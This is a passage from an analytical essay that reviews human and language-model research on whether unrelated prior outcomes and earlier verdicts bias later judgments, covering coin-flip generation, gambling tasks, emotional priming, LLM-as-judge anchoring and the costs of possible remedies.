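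People's judgments can move toward earlier ones (assimilation) or away from them (contrast). *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites studies of sports competitions and televised talent contests that found both. Position in the sequence also affects judgments. In figure skating, performing one place later raises a skater's percentile by 2% on average, so a study of sequences has to separate the effect of the previous judgment from the effect of position.

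### When the outcome comes from another domain

An asylum judge's earlier verdict concerns the same kind of case as the next one, so the closest human parallel to a failed invoice affecting a code review is an event outside the job, such as a football game. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, examined the sentences that 209 Louisiana judges gave to 9,234 young first-time offenders during the football seasons of 1996 to 2012. They compared weeks after games by Louisiana State University (LSU), whose team has an enormous following in the state, with weeks when the team didn't play.

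They used bookmakers' point spreads to separate surprising results from expected ones, and counted a loss as an upset if LSU had been favored to win by at least four points. Sentences were about 32 days longer after an upset loss, or 6% of the average of 514 days. Sentence length includes probation as well as custody, and the chance of custody did not change. Unexpected wins had no detectable effect, and neither did losses in games that bookmakers had expected to be close.

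The alleged offenses took place at least two months before the games, so the football results could hardly have been evidence about the cases. Eren and Mocan found no effect from other prominent teams' games or from LSU's game the following week. The effect was larger for judges with an undergraduate degree from LSU. The ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds*, which covered an earlier version of the research, reported sentence increases of 74 days for those judges, 46 days for Black defendants and 8 days for white defendants.

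The main weakness is that there were only 14 upset losses, followed by 781 sentences. In Eren and Mocan's fullest model, the standard error is about 13 days and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6 to 58 days. In their simplest model, the estimate is 34 days with a standard error of 19, which is not significant at the 5% level. The subgroup estimates rest on even fewer cases. Another study of courts reported that judges were more likely to grant parole after a meal break, but critics questioned whether the order of the cases was random. Eren and Mocan's comparison depends less on case order, because the court assigned cases at random and the upset losses happened outside the court.

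Unrelated good news also seems to affect decisions. Otto, Fleming and Glimcher (2016), in *Unexpected but Incidental Positive Outcomes Predict Real-World Gambling*, found that New Yorkers bought more lottery tickets when local teams did better than expected or the weather was unexpectedly sunny. Their data covered two years of daily purchases in 174 neighborhoods, according to Newswise. The increase was at most 0.5%, or about $160,000, according to The Drop's trade report *Unexpected Sunshine or Sports Win Shows Increase in Inclination to Gamble*. Sunshine might also bring more people past the shops that sell tickets, but that would not so easily explain the effect of sports results.

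In both studies the effect follows surprises, which fits the idea that mood is a running average of good and bad surprises. But neither study measured mood, and both infer individual behavior from patterns across many days. Eldar and colleagues' wheel-of-fortune experiment gives more direct evidence that a chance outcome can change a person's later choices, though only among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable.

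### What this suggests about agents

The human evidence gives conflicting predictions for the agent with the failed invoice. If the agent sees its record as a performance, as people see a basketball player's, it may expect another failure and send the code back. Assimilation or something like a bad mood would also make it more likely to do so. If it alternates its verdicts as asylum judges do, or if the code looks good next to the botched invoice, it will be more likely to approve. A test that only checks whether agents become more negative after a failure could miss the effects that make approval more likely, and opposite effects could cancel out in an average.

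The evidence is more consistent about where any effect should be largest. Earlier calls swayed umpires most on borderline pitches, and earlier decisions swayed judges most when the cases were similar and heard close together. An agent will probably reject obviously broken code whatever came before, so a borderline code change is a better test. An earlier code review should also sway the agent more than an earlier invoice would. Even then, the effect may be only a few percentage points, as it was for the judges.

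The analogy between people and language models is limited because earlier outcomes persist differently in each. A football defeat can affect a judge's decisions even if nobody mentions it at work, and in Louisiana the effect lasted about a week. An outcome stops influencing a language model as soon as every trace of it is deleted, but a failure left in the conversation is still there word for word a hundred tasks later.

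What helped people may not help agents either. More experienced judges alternated less, but a model with fixed weights doesn't gain experience in that way. Paying people for accuracy also helped, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model. Models have also learned from text in which people both commit these fallacies and explain why they are wrong. A model may therefore correctly say that coin flips are independent and still make the same mistake after a streak in its own work.

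## Streaks, wins and losses in models' choices

A language model's response to chance is easiest to study within one series, such as coin flips or slot machine spins. Such a series can reveal the hot-hand or gambler's fallacy, but it rarely shows whether unrelated outcomes affect a later choice. A model that doesn't know a slot machine's odds should learn from each spin, so earlier spins are relevant even if it weighs them badly. Few researchers have placed something plainly unrelated before the choice, and their results differ.

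### Coin flips that alternate too often

Some early GPT models wrote coin flips with too few streaks. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked models to simulate a coin with a stated chance of tails. They collected 200 sequences of 50 flips from each model at each of 13 probabilities. GPT-3.5 avoided long runs, and the share of tails in its sequences stayed closer to the stated chance than it would with real flips. When the stated chance was 50%, it mostly alternated heads and tails. ChatGPT was more erratic. When the stated chance of tails was above 50%, most of its sequences ended up repeating tails.

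A simple rule reproduces part of GPT-3.5's behavior. Let p be the stated chance of tails and m the share of tails among the last five flips. The rule sets the chance of tails on the next flip at

2p − m

or at 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. For a fair coin that has just landed on tails four times out of five, it gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, when the true chance is still 0.5.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, found that a wider set of models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, alternated too much. They asked the models for 20 coin flips and split the output into overlapping sequences of eight. Eight fair flips switch between heads and tails an average of 3.5 times out of a possible seven. Most models averaged about five switches (71%), even at a high temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. People alternate about 60% of the time.

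The researchers then described the same fair process in eight ways, including die rolls, a random walk and the assignment of patients to treatment or control. All six models alternated more than half the time under every description, and Llama 3.1 reached 80% when assigning patients. The layout of the answer had a larger effect. Llama 3 alternated 65% of the time with spaces between the letters, but only 38% without them. Spacing should not affect a fixed belief about coins, so the alternation comes at least partly from how the model writes out the sequence.

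The models don't seem to have copied their pattern of coin flips from training text. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched half a million Wikipedia documents and half a million from a large collection of web pages, and found no written-out series of ten or more coin flips. They found 13 on a statistics forum. Where the letters H and T did appear in sequence, mostly in computer code, an H followed an H between 62% and 81% of the time, whereas the models more often follow an H with a T. They conclude that the models generalize from a broader notion of randomness. But they searched only samples of text, and a search for strings of letters would miss descriptions of what a random sequence looks like.

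Generating too many alternations is also different from the gambler's fallacy about a coin that someone else flips. A model told to "Flip 20 fair coins" has no coin, so it has to write a list that looks random. A person could write the same list and still know that the chance of heads is always 1/2. Neither research team had models bet on the next flip of an actual coin.

When the prompt supplied the first coin flips, the models tended to continue their pattern. Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave models the start of a sequence, and all but GPT-3.5 continued it with a similar mix of repeats and alternations. Bigelow and colleagues prompted a GPT-3.5 model with repetitions of a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. With only a few repetitions, the model still produced random-looking flips, but with enough of them it switched abruptly to copying the pattern. Continuing a real pattern is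 sensible, but the same mechanism could lead a model to continue a streak that arose by chance. These tests don't show how often that happens.

Newer models still can't choose at random without help. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to pick one of two letters with a stated probability between 1% and 99%. None did so reliably. Showing the models their previous choices didn't solve the problem, but a random-number tool helped a great deal. In one version of a two-player game, where the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either option, the three commercial models each picked whichever option came first in the prompt in at least 348 of 360 replies. Because Foster varied the order, each option's average share was still close to one half.

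Those replies came from fresh conversations, so the model had no earlier outcome to react to. An agent that rejects nearly every borderline code change after a failed invoice may do so regardless of the failure. The failure has an effect only if the agent is less likely to reject the same changes without it.

### Betting after wins and losses

In a betting game, outcomes come from outside the model and change how much money it has left. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a slot machine that wins 30% of the time and pays three times the bet. Each dollar bet therefore loses ten cents on average, and the best way to keep the money is not to play. A game started with $100 and lasted until the model stopped or went bankrupt. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it could bet any whole-dollar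 amount from $5 to $100. Both sets of games used 32 versions of the prompt.

The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games with fixed bets and 5% to 72% with variable bets. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the largest increase, from 0.4% to 72.3%.

Lee and colleagues also tracked each bet as a share of the money left. Under variable betting, this share rose by an average of 58% after one loss and 28% after one win. After streaks of up to five wins or losses, it still rose more than under fixed betting. Betting more after losses fits a belief that a win is due, and betting more after wins fits a belief in the hot hand.

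These averages overstate how strongly the models reacted. After a loss, the same bet is a larger share of the balance, so a $10 bet goes from 10% of $100 to 11% of $90. This effect alone raised the share by 10% in the fixed-bet games. The averages also count every decrease as zero, which makes random variation look like escalation. A model that chose between $10 and $20 by coin toss each round would show an average rise of about 25%, even if its balance stayed the same.

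A smaller experiment with Llama gives better evidence that the decision after a loss matters. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when the researchers set the bet at $70, in 5% when it chose a bet of up to $70 once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. It usually stopped at its first loss when it couldn't change the bet, but played about 16 rounds when it could. In a repeat of the comparison, it placed no bet in 44 of the 100 games with a fixed bet. Much of the difference in bankruptcies therefore comes from whether the model keeps playing, or plays at all.

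Lee and colleagues also found the language of gambling fallacies in the models' written reasoning, mostly under the conditions that produced risky play. Such language is weak evidence of what caused a bet. Some versions of the prompt mentioned hidden patterns, which may have encouraged this language.

The models played badly, but they were responding to earlier spins of the same game, so none of this is contamination from an unrelated task. When the prompt left out the odds, each spin was evidence about the machine. Even when a model knew the odds, each spin changed its balance.

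GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted much less in a similar game. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, told it to play as a rich, middle-income or poor person and to rate the risk each round from 0 to 100. When it played as the poor person, who lasted by far the longest, its ratings showed almost no trend over the game (their correlation with the round number was 0.03). This doesn't rule out reactions to streaks, because ratings that rise after each loss and fall after each win would also show no trend.

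On one of Dubedy's machines, the chance of winning started at 40% and rose by five percentage points with each loss, up to 80%, so a player who thought a win was due would have been right. GPT-4.1 rated this machine's fairness at 55 out of 100, about the same as the 54 it gave a machine with a constant 35% chance of winning. It missed a real link between outcomes rather than inventing a false one.

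### Losses that are over

A slot-machine game is a single episode, so it can't show whether an outcome loses its influence once the episode ends. Research on the *realization effect* comes closer to testing this. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, and less after a loss they have settled. If models also treated settled losses as over, marking the end of a task might by itself limit how much its outcome affects later decisions.

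Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, described open and settled gains and losses to several models. They then asked each model for a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs in the next gambling session and a preferred level of risk. Across more than 53,000 usable bets, the models responded to the descriptions but differed from people. They bet more after larger settled losses than after a small one, whereas people become more cautious after a settled loss.

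Walsh and Barkett also examined the activations of one small model, Gemma 3 4B. These numbers, which the network computes as it processes text, differed reliably between prompts about open and settled outcomes. The researchers then shifted the activations toward "settled" or toward "open" while the model answered, but the median change in the bet was zero at every strength they tried. Gemma's activations thus encoded whether an outcome was settled, but this information, at least in the form the researchers isolated, did not control the bet. An agent's activations might likewise encode that the invoice job is finished while its failure still affects the code review.

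This experiment is closer to a test of contamination than a continuous game is, because a loss in one casino session is little evidence about the odds in the next. But both sessions involve the same activity, and a large loss changes what a gambler can afford. The losses were also only described to the models, which had not made the bets themselves.

### Which outcomes count most

Models that learn from repeated choices give some outcomes far more weight than others. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had Claude 1.2, an early Anthropic model, choose between two slot machines in each of four imaginary casinos. A win paid 50 cents and a loss paid nothing. The researchers fitted a standard model of learning to its choices, in which V is the expected payoff of a machine and r the payoff it has just given:

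V(new) = V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. Schubert and colleagues allowed two separate rates, and found values of 0.86 when the payoff was better than expected and 0.08 when it was worse. An estimate of 25 cents for a machine would rise to 46.5 cents after a win but fall only to 23 cents after a loss. Seven other models, including GPT-4, also had different rates for the two cases.

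The imbalance disappeared when the prompt attributed the choices to someone else. An agent may therefore respond differently to an outcome presented as its own in its history than to the same outcome in a colleague's report. In another task, the researchers also revealed what the other machine would have paid, and Claude 1.2 learned more from bad news about that machine than from good. Simple networks that the researchers trained to maximize earnings in such games developed the same pattern, so unequal learning isn't necessarily a fault.

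Schubert and colleagues mixed the visits to the four casinos in one history, so results from Casino 1 appeared between two decisions about Casino 4. This would have been a good opportunity to look for spillover between separate problems. But the fitted model gave every machine its own estimate and updated it only from that machine's payoffs, so it could not detect whether a loss in one casino affected a choice in another.

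The most recent outcome can also outweigh all the others. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose between two options over 100 rounds, and showed them the results of both options after each round. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points per round.

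After losing 10 points on option B, the models mostly avoided it in the next round. Two rounds after the loss, the effect had almost vanished and they went back to choosing B. People reacted less sharply but for longer. They were most willing to risk B three rounds after the loss, and then grew more cautious again.

Horowitz and Plonsky compared the choices with simple rules to see which strategy they resembled. The table shows how often each group's choices matched two of these rules, averaged over four tasks. The models received their history either as an ongoing chat or as a full list of past results in every prompt.

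| Participants | Chose what paid best in the last round | Chose what had paid best on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, full list | 84% | 67% |
| Gemini, chat | 91% | 57% |
| GPT, full list | 82% | 61% |
| GPT, chat | 78% | 51% |
| People | 67% | 65% |

All four versions of the models followed the last result more closely than people did. This resembles the hot-hand fallacy, but the participants didn't know that the odds were fixed, so it was reasonable to give recent results some extra weight. The outcomes were relevant, but the models put too much weight on the latest one.

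If the effects of outcomes from other tasks fade as quickly, the failed invoice would matter most when the code review comes straight after it. Horowitz and Plonsky's results can't show whether this is so, because every new round also brought a new payoff that could displace the old one. In an office agent's session, the next few decisions may produce no clear result, so there may be nothing to displace the failed invoice.

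### Unrelated scenes and pictures

Two groups of experiments put unrelated material in a model's context before it made a choice. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a short scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the conversation while the model played the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game from psychology in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money in the long run because of large penalties, and the other two pay $50 a card and make money overall.

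Ho and colleagues ran four models in three kinds of agent, including one based on Reflexion. On average, the emotional scenes did not significantly change how well the agents chose between the decks, but anger changed how soon some agents settled on one deck. A simple agent running on Qwen2.5-7B settled about 11 rounds earlier after an angry scene than after none, while the same agent running on GPT-oss-20b settled later. The Qwen result remains significant after correction for testing twelve combinations of model and agent (p = 0.0003), but the agent's choices in rounds 21 to 40 were not reliably better or worse.

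An angry scene is no evidence about a deck of cards, so these changes show that something irrelevant influenced the models' choices, though not that models generally choose worse in a bad "mood". With 18 runs for each configuration, the researchers could easily have missed a modest average effect, and opposite effects in different models would tend to cancel out when the results were combined.

Zheng (2025), in *Memory and Generative AI*, found a more consistent influence. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, made six investment decisions in a row, 100 times each. A bond always paid $3. A stock paid $10 or lost $10, and it was either good, with a 75% chance of gaining, or bad, with a 25% chance. The models had to learn which kind it was from its payments. If k of the first n payments were gains, the probability that the stock is good is

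1 / (1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ)

After one gain and no losses, this is 0.75 and the stock's expected payment is $2.50, so the bond is better. After two gains, it is 0.9 and the expected payment is $4, so the stock is better.

Before each decision, Zheng showed each model a randomly chosen picture and asked what memories it brought to mind. The pictures ranged from a marriage proposal to a murder scene, and ten volunteers had rated how positive or negative each one was. Zheng told the models that the picture was unrelated to the investment, but they still chose the stock about 40% of the time after the most negative pictures and 52% after the most positive. The effect remained when Zheng accounted for earnings and earlier probability estimates.

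However, the models' stated probability that the stock was good averaged about 50%, whatever they had just seen. The pictures therefore changed the models' choices without visibly changing their beliefs, an inconsistency that the argument from expected utility rules out. Similarly, asking an agent how likely the code is to work might not reveal that an earlier failure has affected its decision to approve the code.

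Some pictures were about financial markets, such as one of the investor Warren Buffett smiling in front of piles of cash, and a model might have taken them as a hint about stocks despite the instructions. But pictures of sport and terrorism also had an effect, while pictures of the weather did not. The result for sport resembles the longer sentences that Louisiana judges gave after football upsets, although the model, unlike the judges, had to describe its associations just before choosing.

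The two sets of results may differ partly because of timing. Ho and colleagues introduced one scene before 100 rounds of informative feedback, while Zheng showed a new picture before every choice and allowed only a one-word answer. Thinking before answering also seems to help, since decisions became almost rational when Zheng used reasoning models or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Of these, Zheng's experiment comes closest to testing contamination, because the picture was random, irrelevant and labeled as such. It still differs from the office agent's situation, because the picture of a defeated team showed someone else's failure, while the rejected invoice was the agent's own work.

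## Earlier verdicts and the next judgment in one conversation

When a model grades many items in one conversation, its input for each new item includes its earlier verdicts. Companies use models this way to review code, moderate comments and score other models' answers, because one set of instructions can then serve a whole batch. Each item is a short episode, and the verdict is its outcome. If the office agent has just sent back nine code changes, it may judge the tenth differently than if it had seen only that one.

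Assimilation would make a tenth rejection more likely, and contrast would make it less likely. The hot-hand fallacy could cause assimilation and the gambler's fallacy could cause contrast, but as with the asylum judges, the direction of the shift alone doesn't prove that a fallacy is at work. Researchers could test for one by asking the model to predict the verdict before it sees the code, but none of the experiments below did this.

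Any run of earlier verdicts may also shift the next one in the same direction, such as toward rejection, whether they were approvals, rejections or a mix. An experiment can detect this only if it includes both a fresh-context baseline and a history with equal numbers of approvals and rejections.

Some influence from earlier items is reasonable. Wang and Pananjady point out that graders often have no absolute measure of quality and compare each candidate with those they have already seen. "Production-ready" is a vague standard for code, and past verdicts may indicate how strictly to apply it. Those verdicts are then evidence about the standard, though not about the new code. A shift in the next verdict is contamination only if the agent could already apply the standard without them.

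### Labeled examples and graded batches

An early form of the effect appeared in few-shot prompts, which give a model a few labeled examples before the item it has to label. *Calibrate Before Use*, a 2021 paper by Tony Zhao and colleagues, showed that models are biased toward the most common label among the examples and toward the labels of the last few. If five of the six restaurant reviews in a prompt are positive, the model is more likely to label the seventh positive too.

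Both tendencies are forms of assimilation. Leaning toward the majority label can be sensible, because the examples may show how common positive reviews are, but there is less reason to lean toward the last label when the order is arbitrary. Wu and Griffiths found in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that newer models showed stronger position effects than their predecessors.

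When models grade a whole batch at once, their scores can shift in the opposite direction. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had models score how well passages answered a search query, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (an exact answer). For each query, such as "how long is life cycle of flea", they picked four or eight passages with a correct score of 2. They placed four or eight other passages before these, which either all deserved a 0 or all deserved a 3. The model scored the whole batch in one reply. The researchers ran 20 trials for each of ten queries.

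GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave the same passages lower scores after excellent passages than after useless ones, at every batch length. Earlier research found the same contrast in human assessors and called it threshold priming, because the first items seem to set the threshold for later ones. Llama 2 70B showed the contrast only in the shortest batches. It showed no significant difference in longer batches, and in the longest it gave slightly higher scores after excellent passages (p = 0.049).

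The prompt defined each score in words, so the quality of the earlier passages should not have mattered. The experiment had no fresh-context baseline, so it can't show whether the useless passages raised the later scores, the excellent ones lowered them, or both. It also can't separate the effect of the earlier passages from the effect of the scores the model gave them.

### A larger test with a baseline

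*AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026), short for "accumulated message effect on LLM judgments", included the baseline and used many more verdicts. The first version, from May 2026, covered 11 models, and a June revision added a twelfth. The models answered one of three yes-or-no questions: whether a piece of code was production-ready, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each question had 21 test items, of which seven were clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad.

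The models judged each item in a fresh conversation and also after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 finished judgments of other items in the same domain. The verdicts in a history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Sid-Ali constructed these histories in advance and made every verdict in them correct, so a mostly-"no" history contained mostly bad items. With ten repetitions, each model that completed the full set received 8,190 calls, and the total across all models was 84,088.

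Sid-Ali calculated a bias score for each combination of model, item and history:

bias score = P(target answer after history) − P(target answer in a fresh conversation)

The target answer is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after a mostly-"no" or balanced one. The average score across all combinations was about −0.05, or −5 percentage points. Ten of the twelve models had an average reliably different from zero. The effect was largest in code review, averaging −0.106 in the May version, compared with −0.030 for comments and −0.024 for meals.

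In about 15% of the combinations, the model's most common answer after the history differed from its most common answer without it. Some of these differences would have appeared by chance between two sets of fresh conversations. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports tests of other biases in model judges and counts only changes beyond chance. Averaged over twelve tests, the median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o. Newer models therefore don't seem to be much better at ignoring irrelevant cues in general.

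Longer histories had no larger effect than shorter ones. The score changed by −0.00005 per additional verdict, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the shortest history contained five verdicts, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a single verdict, which is the office agent's situation after one failed invoice. In a separate test of the probabilities behind the answers, the effect also leveled off by five verdicts in GPT-4.1 Nano, but less cleanly in Llama 3.2 3B.

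History had a larger effect on items about which the model was already unsure. In the May version, the average score was −0.041 for items that received the same answer in every fresh conversation and −0.127 for those with the most divided answers. This doesn't necessarily mean that models rely more on history when in doubt. Suppose history adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of "yes", which for a probability p are

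ln(p / (1 − p))

Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%. The same shift is therefore easy to detect on a borderline item but almost impossible to detect in ten answers about a clear one.

Missing answers make the size of the effect uncertain. Sid-Ali's software couldn't extract a yes or no from 7.1% of the replies, often because the model had written that the answer depended on circumstances. The share was 9.7% in fresh conversations and 6.3% to 7.4% in conversations with a history. The overall effect is −0.17 standard deviations of the scores. Filling in the missing answers to weaken the effect as much as possible would make it −0.025, and filling them in to strengthen it as much as possible would make it −0.32. Neither extreme is likely, but the true effect could be much stronger or weaker than the published estimate.

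### Which way the verdicts moved

The scores point to something other than the shift toward the conversation's prevailing verdict that Sid-Ali describes. The same interpretation as Sid-Ali's appears under the heading "Assimilation, not contrast" in chutapp's *AMEL*, the repository that holds the study's code and data. But the average score was about −0.11 after mostly-"no" histories, where the target answer is "no". By the formula, this means the models said "no" less often after those histories than in a fresh conversation. The table converts the averages for all three kinds of history into changes in the share of "yes" answers.

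| Earlier verdicts | Average bias score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.11 | +11 points |
| Balanced | −0.10 | +10 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.05 | +5 points |

"Yes" answers increased least after mostly-"yes" histories, where assimilation would have produced the largest increase. The average increase was between eight and nine points. The overall score of −0.05 understates this increase because more "yes" answers raise the score after one kind of history and lower it after the other two.

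Two results for GPT-4.1 Nano contradict Sid-Ali's description, which would be right if a negative score meant more "no" answers for every target. An appendix lists the model's answers for five borderline comments, including a complaint that a product is a waste of money. The model called each comment inappropriate all ten times in fresh conversations and appropriate all ten times after ten mostly-"no" verdicts, and each comment's score is −1. Sid-Ali also recorded the probability that the model gave to "yes" as the first word of its answer about code. This averaged 0.13 in fresh conversations and was higher after both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories.

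In the June version, Sid-Ali acknowledges that the five comments moved away from the earlier verdicts but still describes the overall effect as a pull toward them. For the other models, the reading in the table holds only if the analysis followed the published formula. The repository's data format includes the kind of history and the answer for each call, so anyone could check this by counting.

If the formula is right, most of the effect comes from having any history of verdicts, with a smaller contrast effect on top. Let g be a general increase in "yes" answers and c the contrast, and suppose the two simply add:

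after mostly "no": g + c = 11

after mostly "yes": g − c = 5

This gives g = 8 and c = 3. A balanced history should then add 8 points, but it added 10, so the split is only approximate. The contrast is clearer for borderline items. In Sid-Ali's regression, "yes" answers to these items rose by about 21 points after mostly-"no" histories, 16 after balanced ones and 4 after mostly-"yes" ones.

This account also explains two of Sid-Ali's other findings. Negative histories had about 1.5 times the effect of positive ones, as expected if contrast adds to the general increase after rejections and partly cancels it after approvals. Sid-Ali also reports that models conformed to the history when it agreed with an item's correct answer and resisted it otherwise. Nearly all the change came from items whose listed answer was "yes", because answers to clearly bad items hardly changed and Sid-Ali coded the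 borderline items as "yes". For these items, an additional "yes" counts as conforming after approvals and as resisting after rejections.

The general increase seems to come mainly from earlier verdicts rather than the length of the conversation. Sid-Ali replaced 50 balanced judgments with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, and tested two models on code review. The scores moved closer to zero, from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Sid-Ali attributes most of the original shift to the direction of the earlier verdicts, but those verdicts were balanced, so they had no overall direction.

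Sid-Ali tested the effect of position on the same two models by putting five mostly-"no" verdicts at the start of a 50-verdict history, at the end or spread throughout. The other 45 verdicts were balanced. The average scores ranged from −0.36 to −0.39, and Sid-Ali concluded that five skewed verdicts in any position are enough to produce the full effect. However, the same models averaged about −0.38 after 50 balanced verdicts, so the five skewed verdicts may have added nothing.

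Verdicts that move away from the fresh-context baseline could even be more accurate. A third of the code items were clearly good, yet GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of only 0.13 when it saw them without a history. The model may have been too strict, and examples of approved code may have taught it what "production-ready" meant. This would fit the small effect of factual questions and the early leveling off, but the bias score measures only how far verdicts moved, not their accuracy.

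### A score attached to the item itself

Scores do move toward an earlier verdict when the verdict appears to concern the same item. In many automated systems, a judge rejects an answer, another model revises it, and the old score stays in the input when the judge scores the revision. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing score. In some trials, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the scoring criteria. In others, a note described the answer as a revision, or gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers chose the prior score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was always a failing score.

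Across 192,000 calls, the note with a prior score reliably lowered the scores of seven of the eight models. Scores fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and their passing rates fell by 22 and 14 percentage points respectively. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose scores fell by an average of only 0.01 points. Code review was the least affected kind of task, though it was the most affected in Sid-Ali's experiment. Its scores fell by an average of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing.

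In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, the prior scores were random, but the judges weren't told this. A genuine earlier score would be some evidence about the answer, so using it was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment shows that a second judgment isn't independent of the first, which matters to anyone who treats the two as separate opinions. It doesn't show contamination, because the earlier score appeared relevant to the judgment.

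The presence of a prior score sometimes mattered more than its value. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave the answer an average score of 5.00 without a note and 4.36 with a note that included a prior score. The attempt number and the layout of the note may also have contributed to this drop. Whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference on that task, but on a summarization task, the new score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the prior one.

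Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on business messages that people had already checked against a set of rules. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the old label, but only 11.3% when it did. On 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly, adding a wrong label to the input reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. This experiment shows that an earlier verdict made the judge less accurate, which Sid-Ali's experiment did not show.

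### Remedies and their costs

The surest remedy is to judge each item in a fresh conversation, which Sid-Ali recommends for important decisions. How much more this costs depends on the method it replaces. The table compares the input for three ways of grading 20 items, assuming 1,000 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens per item, and ignoring the model's replies. The last column assumes the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed, a discount known as prompt caching.

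| Method | Input tokens | Equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|
| All items in one prompt | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| A fresh conversation for each item | 30,000 | 12,900 |
| One growing conversation | 125,000 | 22,400 |

The growing conversation uses the most tokens because the model receives the whole history again with each new item. Sid-Ali expects fresh conversations to cost more because they lose caching. In this example, that is true only if the provider doesn't cache the shared instructions. The fresh conversations then cost 30,000 tokens, compared with 22,400 for the growing conversation.

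Starting a fresh conversation for each item makes verdicts independent of one another, but not necessarily correct. Even without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano would have been too strict about code. Wang and Pananjady mention that organizers of large essay exams keep graders consistent by occasionally giving them calibration essays with feedback. A developer could similarly include the same few graded examples in every prompt. The examples would still influence the verdicts, but every item would have the same history.

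Mixing good and bad items within a batch is cheaper, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Sid-Ali had three models judge all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, so each model could see its own earlier answers. When the items ran from good to bad, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. A perfect judge would have shown a similar rise, because the items were getting worse. Mixing the items removed this trend, but the average bias score was −0.116, further from zero than the −0.015 for the sorted items. Opposite shifts could have canceled out in the sorted batch, so it isn't clear which order was better.

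Another limitation of a random order is that it is fair only on average. Wang and Pananjady point out that each sports competition still uses a single order, so someone has to perform after the best candidate. A developer could run the same batch in several orders and average the verdicts, at several times the cost. Wang and Pananjady instead estimate the true ranking statistically from the scores and the order in which the judge gave them. Their method often beat the raw scores in simulations and in experiments with people, but a code reviewer has to decide whether each change is good enough, which a ranking doesn't show.

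Another approach is to correct the model's probabilities afterward. If tests on known items show that a history adds an amount δ to the log-odds of "yes", the developer can subtract it:

corrected log-odds = observed log-odds − δ

With δ = 1, the correction changes an observed probability of 73% to 50%. Sid-Ali suggests using it when fresh conversations are impractical, but didn't test whether it removes the effect. The correction requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't offer. The developer would also have to estimate δ separately for each model and kind of task, and perhaps for each mix of earlier verdicts.

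Instructions to the judge have had mixed results. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores and other information about revisions, which used 6% more tokens. With this warning, a wrong label no longer reduced its average accuracy on the business messages. But on the one summarization task they tested, a prior score still lowered the new score by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for step-by-step analysis used 18% more tokens and increased the drop to 0.63.

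In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving the judge a personality would reduce threshold priming. A prompt to act like a highly agreeable person reduced it in all eight batch arrangements for two Llama 3 models, but in none for GPT-3.5. The researchers measured only how far the scores moved between batches, not whether they were accurate, so a judge that gave every passage a 2 would count as unbiased.

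## An agent's own successes and failures

An agent's past verdicts on other people's code show little about the agent itself, but a rejected invoice records its own mistake. Such a record could affect a model's later work in at least three ways.

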